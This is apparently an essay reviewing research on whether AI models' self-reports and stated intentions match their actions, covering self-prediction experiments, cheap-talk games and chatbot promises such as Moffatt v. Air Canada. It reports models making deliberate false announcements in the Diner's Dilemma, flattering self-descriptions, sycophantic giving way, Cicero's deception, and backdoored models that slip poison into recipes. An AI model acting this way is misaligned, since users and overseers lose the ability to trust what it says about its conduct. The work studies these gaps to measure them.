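Each test covers a range of conditions. In the test of giving way to users, a condition is an exam subject such as law or physics, and the model has to predict how often it would give way in each. Blandfort and Pawar then correlate the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of +1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the rates, and 0 means that they are no guide to which rates are higher. A model that gives the same figure for every subject scores 0. Averaged over the tests and models, the results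 included these:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| An outside model, given the same record | +0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
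| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact items (average) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | +0.53 |

When the models saw only a description, their reports about themselves were almost useless for telling risky situations from safe ones. Seeing the exact items helped, but about as much as it did when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance, so asking about the model itself neither improved nor clearly worsened the prediction.

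The +0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems. Averaging many answers cancels out random errors, so a group of models might predict a model's behaviour better than that model does, even if each had some knowledge of itself. A fairer test compares how well a model's answers fit its own behaviour and that of other models. With the items in view, the answers correlated +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models.

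The models' behaviour often varied in ways that self-knowledge could have helped them predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the predictable variation in exam accuracy is specific to a particular model, because most models do badly on the same subjects. For breaking airline policy, the figure is about 97 per cent. The models' failure to predict their policy violations is therefore stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge, although they saw only the start of a long exchange with a customer, and even a model with good self-knowledge might struggle to predict the rest.

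After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for how other models behaved, a model's predictions from the exact items still correlated with its own behaviour at +0.12, which is some sign of self-knowledge. But the correlation could come from the model reading the items in a way that the other models happened not to.

A further check shows that such a result can easily mislead. Six models saw exam questions and predicted one another's scores, with each model identified by name. Their predictions about another model fitted their own scores (+0.28) better than that model's scores (+0.21). Apparently, reading a question engaged the model's own way of answering it, and this affected its prediction regardless of which model the prediction was about, as self-simulation also would.

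More capable models were not clearly better at this. On the four tests where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them fairly, the self-reports of the most capable models scored 0.02 higher than those of the others, though the margin of error is wide enough to allow for a modest advantage.

### Flattering answers and statements of policy

The models did rate themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is bad, they predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower when given a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact items. They weren't just giving themselves lower numbers, because when they predicted exam accuracy from a description, they scored themselves 7 points higher than AI agents in general.

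Blandfort and Pawar traced some of this to the wording of the question. When they asked six models what "you" would do, 72 per cent of the answers were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent when they asked about a typical AI agent. Where the answers differed most, the model answered the "you" question by denying that it would do the thing, but gave an estimated frequency for agents in general. The answer about agents in general might include, for example, the observation that a typical assistant gives a lot of weight to a user's confidence.

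The question "Would you?" seems to invite a statement of policy, but the experimenters score the answer as a forecast. People also answer such questions by stating a policy. If Tom asks Nadia whether she would ever read his letters and she says no, she isn't estimating how often she would read them. If she later reads one, Anscombe would say that her mistake was in what she did, not in her judgement of what she would do. One might say the same of a model that answers "0 per cent" and then gives way to a user.

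That defence needs evidence that something in the model was settled when it answered, and these experiments provide none. The models' answers about themselves also matched their particular habits no better than their general answers did. Blandfort and Pawar compared the difference between a model's two answers with how its behaviour departed from the average, and found no relation. Whether or not the defence holds, "I would not" gives a user only weak evidence about what this particular model does, and it probably makes the model's behaviour sound better than it is.

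However, a low correlation doesn't show that most of a model's statements are false. Suppose a coding agent leaves the tests alone in 98 to 100 per cent of repairs, whatever the kind of repair, and always says that it will. Its statements are nearly always right, but they don't correlate with its behaviour because they never vary. Blandfort and Pawar left out cases where a model's behaviour hardly varied, including those of several of the most capable models on the tests of tool misuse and blackmail. Their results therefore provide little evidence about things that a model almost never does.

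### Training a model on its own record

If models lack self-knowledge because nothing in their training rewards it, developers could try to train them to have it. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The records showed how much more readily each model endorses something when endorsing it means answering "yes" rather than "no", a habit that varies a lot between models. After training, the models predicted this habit much better. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour rose from −0.17 to +0.72.

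But the training also changed the habit. The trained Qwen2.5-72B's predictions matched its behaviour before training (correlation 0.95) better than its behaviour afterwards (0.85). The developers could measure the new behaviour and train the model on that, but this might change the behaviour again. The process ends only if a round of training leaves the behaviour unchanged. Gemma came close to this in one round, because its behaviour barely changed. Ola faces a similar problem with her trips to the shop, except that her announcements change her behaviour directly, without any retraining.

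The improvement didn't generalise far. The models became better at describing their demographic bias, but partly because training had made their behaviour more like that of other models, and so easier to predict even without self-knowledge.

### Stating an intention and then acting

Questions about rates may be the wrong ones for finding a link between what models say and what they do. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) used questions based on Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. These are about a specific act in a specific setting, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" in a card game.

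The researchers gave eleven models four tasks. The first was a card game in which the models could turn over more cards to win more points, at a growing risk of loss. The second, modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what others say. The third measured honesty by comparing the models' stated confidence with how they later revised it. The fourth tested for implicit bias by checking whether the models linked words in stereotyped ways when sorting them.

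Each model did a task 54 times, with different random seeds, temperatures, instructions and versions of the questions. The correlations therefore show whether, for example, a model acted more cautiously in runs where it reported a stronger intention to be careful. The questions and the task were in the same session in half of the comparison, and in separate sessions with the same settings in the other half.

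| Task | Same session | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questions and the task were in the same session, the pooled correlation for the first three tasks was +0.40, within the range psychologists find for people's intentions. Answers to questions about broad personality traits did not predict behaviour. However, the honesty figures in the table come from questions about the models' attitudes, not their intentions. The strongest correlation for intentions was +0.47, for sycophancy, and it disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate sessions.

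Kocielnik and colleagues offer two explanations for why a self-report might match behaviour. One is a common cause, such as a tendency from training that shapes both the report and the act. The match should then persist in a new session, because the tendency is still there. The other is priming, in which the model can see its earlier answers when it acts and continues in a similar way. The match should then disappear when those answers are no longer in view.

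They checked whether the models' self-reports or their behaviour had changed between the two kinds of session. Self-reports about sycophancy were fairly similar in both (a correlation of +0.59), but sycophantic behaviour was not (−0.02). The questionnaire had been influencing the models' behaviour, so removing it changed what they did. On the implicit bias test, though, behaviour was almost identical with or without the questionnaire (+0.98).

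This is good evidence of priming, but it doesn't show that the models' own statements primed them. Opening a new session removes the experimenters' questions along with the model's answers. Those questions describe a policy, such as playing for big gains, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy when asked to assess it. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could keep the questions but replace the model's answers with opposite ones. If the model then acted on the replacements, that would show that its apparent answers affect its behaviour, and not just the questions.

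When a model's self-reports match its behaviour in a separate session, the match may come from the opening instructions and temperature that both sessions shared, rather than from a lasting feature of the model. Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall across sessions. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from +0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports steadier from one session to the next, but didn't restore the match with behaviour for any model that had lost it.

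On the implicit bias task, models were more biased in runs where they reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias, whether the report and the task took place in one session or two. A researcher who knew this could predict behaviour by reversing the reports. A self-report can therefore carry information about behaviour and still mislead anyone who takes it at face value.

### Changing what a model says without changing what it does

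If a self-report and an act have a common cause, changing that cause should change both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four small open models using activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity. This let them add the same pattern while a model filled in a risk questionnaire and, in a separate session, while it played a risk-taking game.

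A pattern's effect depended heavily on where it came from. Patterns based on descriptions of adventurous people usually made the models describe themselves as greater risk-takers, with a clear effect in 31 of 40 comparisons, but had no clear effect on how the models played in any of 40 comparisons. Patterns based on the models' own choices in a game strongly affected play in all 16 comparisons but had little effect on the questionnaires. In a different game of risk, only 7 per cent of the effect on play remained.

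Instructions for a particular game seemed to affect both. But when the researchers removed superficial cues from these patterns, such as a preference for larger numbers, only about a third of the effect on play remained. They also combined patterns to make a model call itself more cautious while taking more risks, which worked for 69 to 89 per cent of the combinations they tried.

In these models, what they say about risk and how they play don't seem to come from a single disposition. The models are much smaller than the ones most people use, and risk is only one trait, so larger models may differ. The result still matters to anyone who finds a high correlation between self-reports and behaviour elsewhere. Sam's statements were as accurate as Ola's until Tom paid him to say something else. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to describe itself as careful might change its descriptions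 without changing its conduct, and nobody could tell this from a high correlation measured before the training.

### Questionnaires designed for language models

Critics of earlier questionnaires reasonably complained that psychologists had written them for people. A model's answer to whether it is outgoing may be a poor guide to its behaviour because the word doesn't describe how models differ. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave each of 25 models every item 30 times and compared their answers with how 151 people rated samples of the models' writing.

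The models' answers were very consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. This correlation compares models with each other, so it suggests that a buyer choosing between two models would learn very little by asking each how cautious it is. It doesn't show that Contreras's questions work worse than the ones about card games, because Blandfort and Pawar compare situations, and the questions about planned behaviour compare runs of one model.

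Caution was one of the clearest cases where self-reports failed to predict behaviour. People agreed more about how guarded the models were than about any other quality, yet the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at −0.14 with these ratings. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40, but with only 25 models that could be chance, and the models' answers about their wordiness hardly predicted how many words they wrote.

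Contreras also had other language models rate the samples. The original models' self-reports of how helpful and engaged they were correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. He treats this difference as suggestive rather than established, but a company that used one model to check another's self-reports might find more agreement than its customers would.

Other recent studies, using different measures, also found a gap between self-reports and behaviour. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average difference of 22.7 percentage points between models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour. The largest gap was in impulsiveness under stress, where the models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in concrete situations. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to pick their typical behaviour in everyday tasks from a list, and their choices only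 partly agreed with what they most often did.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses records of tasks that agents had already carried out instead of artificial test situations. This matters because a model may behave differently if the situation looks like a test. This paper, too, finds a gap between how the agents described themselves and what they did.

### Getting a model to report a hidden habit

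All of these results concern what models say in answer to ordinary questions, which might not bring out all the information a model contains about its behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, report more favourable results, but the self-reports in their experiments come from extra training.

Kutsyk and Zieliński use versions of a model that have learned a hidden habit. One version answers in French whenever a rare marker appears in the prompt, and another slips a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes. When asked about itself, such a model usually says only that it is helpful and harmless. Kutsyk and Zieliński compare the model's internal activity on the data that taught it the habit with its activity on ordinary prompts, and treat the difference as a trace of the habit. They then train a small add-on that keeps this trace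 active while the model answers general questions about itself, none of which mention the habit.

With the add-on, all seven versions with a hidden habit reported it at least some of the time. An earlier method worked almost perfectly on some habits, but on others it produced confident descriptions of habits the model didn't have. The new method made about half as many of these errors.

Strengthening the trace can make the model carry out the habit instead of describing it. For example, a model that should say that it sometimes switches to French may answer in French. The researchers needed a second adjustment to keep the answers as plain English descriptions. They therefore built a connection between the habit and the report that the model did not already have.

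The method is useful to a developer who has the model and its training data and wants to know what the model learned, but not to a user who can only ask questions. Its results can't be compared directly with Blandfort and Pawar's figures, because it produces descriptions of a habit, not estimates of how often the model will act on it. It does show that a model's failure to describe a habit is weak evidence that the model lacks the information to do so.

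### Whether anything was settled before the act

A person who has decided to go to the shop can report the decision because she has made it. Most of these experiments use questions about situations the model isn't in, so it has no decision yet to report. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, come closer to testing a reported decision by first asking for a commitment. In 5,760 runs, they asked a model how it would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. Later in the same session, they presented such a conflict, let the model choose, and pushed back against its choice.

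All three models tested said they would comply fully, but they differed in how often they did. Because their commitments were so uniform, they couldn't be used to predict which model would comply less often. The models made these commitments before they knew what the conflict would be, as a new employee might promise on her first morning to follow the rules, so the commitments were more like general policies than decisions about a particular act.

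Kang and colleagues also gave the models a file describing an assistant that never bends the rules, with notes on three occasions when it had resisted pressure. The file made one model much more compliant but had a negligible effect on the other two. So restoring a record of past decisions may do little to guide a model's later behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a memory feature will turn a model's statements into lasting commitments.

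Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for something like an intention inside Claude Opus 4.1. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into one of the model's replies, as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model said the word was an accident. When he also inserted a pattern that represents bread into the model's internal activity before the point where the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended.

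The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal activity and not just on the text. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Lindsey changed the internal state and saw the report change. The report can also be wrong, since the model accepted a word that an experimenter had put there. In a related experiment, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an inserted idea only about 20 per cent of the time, even under the right conditions, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

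The model reported whether a word fitted what it had been about to say. If a coding agent were committed, in Bratman's sense, to leaving the test files alone, that commitment would have to last much longer and affect other choices, such as which files to open.

None of these studies tests for such a state. A researcher could start with a case where general habits don't predict what the agent will do, such as a choice between two equally good repairs. She would let the agent choose one, make the other slightly easier, and see whether the agent kept to its choice. She could then delete the sentence announcing the choice in some runs and reverse it in others. If the agent always followed the sentence, its choice would last only as long as the text did. If it kept to its original choice even when the sentence was reversed, something else would be guiding it, which she could then look for.

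## Experiments in which language models announce an action and then choose

An announcement game, unlike most of the questionnaires, is about a choice the player is about to make. The player says what it will do, and the experimenter compares this with what it then does. As in the trust games with students, a player can gain by saying one thing and doing another.

### A shared restaurant bill

Suppose Nadia and four friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. Each can order an expensive dish, which costs $8 and is worth $10 to whoever eats it, or a cheap dish, which costs $2 and is worth $5. Each diner's payoff is

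value of her own dish − (total bill ÷ 5).

This game is called the Diner's Dilemma. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, use it with these prices, which give Nadia the following payoffs:

| What her four friends order | Nadia orders cheap | Nadia orders expensive |
|---|---|---|
| All cheap | $3.00 | $6.80 |
| All expensive | −$1.80 | $2.00 |

Ordering the expensive dish adds $6 to the bill, but Nadia pays only $1.20 of that and gets $5 more value from her meal. She therefore gains $3.80 whatever the others do. But if all five friends reason this way, each ends up with $2 instead of $3.

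Suppose that each diner tells the others what she will order, and then orders in private. Nothing holds her to what she said, so the announcements are cheap talk. Nadia has good reason to say she will order the cheap dish if she means to, and just as good a reason if she means to order the expensive one and hopes the others won't.

### Announcements that the experimenters assigned

Shi and colleagues gave nine language models this game and five others, with groups of three to five players. They showed each model the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made, and a count of what the other players had announced. They told it to maximise its own payoff and asked for its actual choice, with brief reasoning. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios.

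Not all of these departures would have annoyed the other players. In one game, three people fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total, leaving everyone with nothing. For example, a model has supposedly announced that it will catch two, and the other two players have announced four each. If all three keep to their announcements, the lake will collapse, but the model can prevent this by catching one fish instead of two. Models departed from their announcements 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when their gain harmed the group.

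Another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures and rated how far it acknowledged them. In 54 per cent of cases, the reasoning didn't mention the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the departure. By Shi and colleagues' own counts, this happened in a majority of cases for only four of the nine models, although they describe it as the usual pattern for most of them. The share ranged from 21 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 89 per cent for GPT-5-nano. Failure to mention the announcement is also weak evidence that a model had overlooked it, because the prompt called for only brief reasoning.

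The main objection to calling any of this promise-breaking is that the models had not made the announcements themselves. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations, and argue that a model which departs from an assigned commitment would probably depart from its own too. But in the partner-switching experiment in Jena, students kept their own promises more often than promises somebody else had made to the same partner. The prompt also said only that the model had "announced" an action, and even an announcement of its own might have been a statement of intention and not a promise.

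But assigning announcements is a good way to find out whether they influence what a model does. It works like the coin toss for Ola's statements, because the April experiment pairs every possible announcement with every situation. A model that ignored its announcement would depart from it half the time in the three games with two options, and five times in six in the three games with six options. The average is 66.7 per cent, which is GPT-5-mini's score.

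The overall rate of 56.6 per cent is therefore lower than it would have been if the announcements had made no difference. The effect is clearest in the Public Goods game, in which players choose how many of their five tokens to put into a shared pot. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B departed from their announcements 83 per cent of the time, about the rate expected if they had ignored them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so between 42 and 49 per cent of the time. Qwen3-30B never did, but it may just have repeated the number in the prompt, so this doesn't show that it felt bound by the announcement. Still, some models were influenced by an announcement they hadn't chosen.

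### Announcements that the models made themselves

In a July follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent first wrote a private plan covering what it intended to do, what it would announce and how it would react to the others. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. Finally, each agent saw all the announcements and chose its action in private. After the round, it learned what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

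An agent breaks its announcement if its final act differs from it. Shi and colleagues call the break premeditated if the announcement also differed from the private plan. The premeditation rate is

number of cases where act ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan
÷ number of cases where act ≠ announcement.

An act that meets both conditions must match the plan in a game with two options, but in a game with six it might match neither the plan nor the announcement. Shi and colleagues say they don't count such cases as premeditated, although the printed formula would include them.

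When all five agents were copies of GPT-5.2, they made 1,000 decisions in the Diner's Dilemma and broke their announcements in 967 of them. In 966 of those cases, the plan already differed from the announcement, which gives a premeditation rate of 99.9 per cent.

The table shows how often each model broke its announcements when it played only with copies of itself. The figures in brackets are the share of these breaks that were premeditated, calculated from the published breakdown.

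| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (over 99%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (over 99%) |
| El Farol Bar (going pays only if under half go) | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (over 99%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Fishing | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
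| Weakest Link (rewards depend on the lowest effort) | 15.3% (76%) | 0% (no breaks) | 25.0% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9 per cent in another, and Llama's rate ranged from 10.1 to 98.6 per cent. In the four cases with the highest rates, the agent's private plan nearly always predicted its action, but its announcement did not. The pattern is less regular at lower rates. GPT-5.2 broke nearly three-quarters of its announcements in the fishing game, but had planned only about half of these breaks.

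Models with similar rates of false announcements can also behave in opposite ways. In the Diner's Dilemma, the GPT-5.2 agents announced that they would order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one, so each earned $2. The Llama agents did the reverse and earned almost $3 each. Their announcements were just as false, but their orders left nobody at the table worse off.

A falling rate of broken announcements also does not mean that agents have become more cooperative. The Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and only 6 per cent in the second. Their payoffs stayed at about $2 because they kept ordering the expensive dish and began announcing that they would.

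### Unplanned departures and written plans

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, volunteers get nothing and everyone else gets $1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5. GPT-5.2 broke 292 of its 1,000 announcements in this game, but it had planned to break only 13 of them. Shi and colleagues call the other broken announcements impulsive.

The word "impulsive" may be unfair. An agent that says it will volunteer and then hears somebody else offer has a reason not to volunteer, because one volunteer is enough. It may even have planned for this, since the prompt asked how it would react to the others. If it planned to volunteer unless somebody else did, the experimenters would record "volunteer" as the intended action and count the later change as impulsive, although the agent had followed its plan exactly. Marušić and Schwenkler would call this an incomplete intention, with a condition that the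 record leaves out.

The reaction could also leave a group with no volunteer, in which case everyone loses. This can happen when several agents offer to volunteer and each then relies on the others. It must sometimes have happened in GPT-5.2's groups, because the model's average payoff in this game was −$0.73.

GPT-5.2 sometimes announced something other than its plan and then followed the announcement. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, its plan and announcement differed in 197 decisions, and its act matched the announcement in 184 of them. In the Diner's Dilemma, they differed in 966 decisions, and its act always matched the plan. The private plan therefore doesn't always predict the agent's act better than the announcement does. Agents announced in turn, so some may have changed their plans after hearing earlier announcements and then honestly announced the new ones.

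Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan is text the model has generated and may not reflect the process that produces its choice, so they call their measure self-reported premeditation. Their design is another reason for caution, because the agent saw its plan again both when it announced an action and when it chose. Its final act may match the plan because the agent had already decided when it wrote the plan, or because it follows the plan as an instruction in its prompt. Running some games without the plan in the final prompt would help separate these explanations.

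The prompts may also have encouraged the agents to say one thing and do another. The first prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say. The last is a request for its "ACTUAL action", with a reminder that the choice is private. An agent asked only to tell the others its decision might mislead them less often.

Cicero, an older system that Meta introduced in 2022, played the board game Diplomacy against people. Diplomacy players negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them all at the same time. One part of Cicero chose moves, and a separate language model wrote messages based on the moves Cicero currently planned for itself and the player receiving the message. Cicero could later revise its plan if another move looked better, so a message could accurately state its plan when sent and still turn out to be false.

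Meta's researchers described this design as a way of making Cicero more honest, but Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one of their examples, Cicero agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea and then assured England that it would defend England there. A change of mind doesn't easily explain that. Cicero's plans existed as lists of moves outside the conversation, so a researcher with the records could check what it was planning when it sent each message. In the July experiment, the only plans available are the ones the models wrote down.

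### Messages that make play steadier

Non-binding messages can also make an agent's behaviour more regular. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each choice. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them.

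They also cooperated more. In one game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains by betraying the other. Messages raised cooperation in this game from 58.6 to 82.1 per cent, and the average score from 2.34 to 2.74 points per round. Average payoffs rose in the other three games too. With messages, switching clearly fell in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, but clearly rose in five, all of them in stories about friends or colleagues.

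Part of the average improvement comes from a strange baseline. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of the Qwen agents changed their action after every round, even in a game where one action was always better, so almost anything that broke this pattern would have made them look steadier.

Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the text shown just before each choice, which bears on whether a model's own words make its later choices steadier. Compared with no message, the partner's message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, Qwen's own message by 4.7, and four irrelevant sentences, starting with "The sky is blue", by 7.4. The other three models' own messages had little or no effect. The study can't show whether agents keep their word, because the prompt told them that messages were not binding and asked them not to disclose what they would do, so they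 usually made no announcements that they could break.

These were the models' general remarks, not statements of what they would do, and the models were much smaller than those in the July experiment. Still, the remarks steadied the models less than a sentence about the sky did, so they were not working as commitments.

### Insincerity, a changed mind or cheap talk

A statement of intention is insincere if the speaker has not decided to do what she says. GPT-5.2's announcements in the Diner's Dilemma were insincere in this sense if its written plans are a fair guide to what it had decided. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, many of its departures from its announcements look more like changes of mind, or conditional plans that the experimenters recorded too simply. The April departures were neither insincerity nor changes of mind, because the models had made no statement. At most, they show that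 some models disregarded an announcement attributed to them.

Even a false announcement isn't necessarily a lie in the ordinary sense. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand misleads her opponents, but they have all agreed to a game that allows this. Under the July rules, agents were told to maximise their payoffs and faced no penalty for a false announcement, so a model could reasonably treat announcing as another move in the game. GPT-5.2 also seems to have expected other agents to treat it that way. Its agents in the Diner's Dilemma rated their trust in each other at 1.17 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 1 meant the other agent would definitely defect or lie. After the first few rounds, the announcements can hardly have misled anyone.

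Theories of promising differ on whether an announcement that nobody believes could still bind an agent, as they do when Tom accepts a promise he doesn't believe. The games can't settle this, because nothing in their rules indicates that an announcement gives anyone a claim on the agent.

When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent at a table with four Claude agents, Llama earned an average of $0.02 per round and the Claude agents earned $2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, Llama earned $0.82 and the GPT-5.2 agents earned $2.37. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments and orders something cheap when the others say they will, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat announcements as non-binding.

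The reported figures don't fit well with the explanation that Llama lost money by believing false promises to order cheap. The payoffs imply that Llama ordered cheap in about half of its rounds with Claude and about a third of those with GPT-5.2, while the others nearly always ordered expensive. The Claude agents broke only 14 per cent of their announcements, so they must usually have said that they would order expensive. The GPT-5.2 agents broke 79 per cent, so most of their announcements must have been false promises to order cheap. If Llama had lost money by believing such promises, it should have ordered cheap more often with GPT-5.2 than with Claude. It seems to have lost money mainly because it sometimes ordered cheap while the others ordered expensive.

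A perfect record of keeping announcements is also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its announcements in the Weakest Link game, in which each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own. If everyone else announces 5 and does so, a player does best by choosing 5 too. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) describes how messages can help players in such games settle on the outcome that is best for all of them, even though a player who cooperates alone would do badly. Claude had nothing to gain by breaking its announcements, so keeping them is no evidence that it felt bound by them.

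A better test would change what an announcement means while keeping the payoffs the same. An experimenter could tell some groups that announcements are only talk, and others that an announcement is a promise the other players can waive. If GPT-5.2 kept its word when told an announcement was a promise, its earlier departures would look more like a result of how it understood the rules than a general willingness to deceive. That explanation would be much weaker if it still announced one dish and ordered the other.

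GPT-5.2 can also appear far more trustworthy than it did in the Diner's Dilemma. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games with it, and in some versions they could chat with it first. A single conversation before play raised the people's cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent. GPT-5.2 generally followed the rule it had stated and rarely betrayed its partner first. But it also opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten when nobody could send a message. It may therefore have been describing what it would have done anyway, like Sam, who goes to the shop on most Sundays whatever he says.

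## Promises made by deployed chatbots, and who is bound by them

When an agent in these games didn't do what it had announced, the other players lost a few points. A customer misled by a company's chatbot may lose money and go to court to seek compensation. Few of the recorded disputes concern a promise in the strict sense, because most of the chatbots had described a company's policy rather than said what anyone would do.

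### An end to discount codes

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius decided what to sell, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, customers talked it into handing out many discount codes. One employee questioned giving Anthropic staff a 25 per cent discount when they made up 99 per cent of customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

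Claudius may have lost the plan. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so Claudius relied on notes, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the plan was in them. Or Claudius may have had the plan in its input and given way to the next customer who asked, as Susie gives way to her boyfriend. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. The same tendency may have led Claudius to announce the plan, in which case it agreed with the employee without deciding to carry the plan out.

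Even if Claudius had decided to end the discounts, its announcement was hardly a promise. Customers didn't want an assurance that they would have to pay more, and those who received new discount codes had no reason to complain. A human shopkeeper could drop such a plan without wronging anyone.

Breaking an instruction is different from breaking a promise. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and it failed to follow them when it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. But it hadn't told its customers that it would charge more.

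A later report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, a customer database and an agent called Seymour Cash as chief executive. Cash told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval. It then refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. These approvals made the rule much weaker than it sounded, but they didn't break it. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after Cash arrived, although refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic had also improved the prompts, and employees had grown tired of asking for deals, so the fall in discounts doesn't show that either agent had become better at keeping to a decision.

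### Saying that work will follow

Suppose a chatbot in a plain chat product says, "I will have your report ready on Monday." The model runs only when the software gives it text to continue, so once the reply is complete, no work on the report will happen unless the user writes again. The sentence is a false forecast, and it can't be a decision that guides later work because no such work follows.

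Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a security guard in China whose poetry an AI offered to sign up with its company for 100,000 yuan (about $14,400). The AI suggested a date for the signing, but the deal never happened. Only people at the company could have drawn up a contract, and they receive no instruction to do so when a chatbot makes an offer to a user.

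On 1 April 2025, Claudius said it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It couldn't, because it had no body. But it could ask Andon Labs for physical help, so it might truthfully have said that somebody would bring the products.

Other systems can do work after they reply. If a product has background tasks, the model can schedule one, and at the chosen time the software restarts the model with the stored instructions. In its second phase, Claudius had a tool for setting itself reminders. In such a system, "I will send it on Monday" can be true if the model has created the task and the instructions contain enough to do the work. But the model can also write that sentence without creating a task, so the user should check the schedule.

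A memory feature may put the sentence about Monday back into the model's input when the user returns, but it doesn't start the model on Monday if she doesn't return.

### What courts and companies did about chatbots' words

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. While looking for a flight after a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date, but its reply linked to a page that excluded applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied on time, but the airline refused to pay.

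Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, for a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

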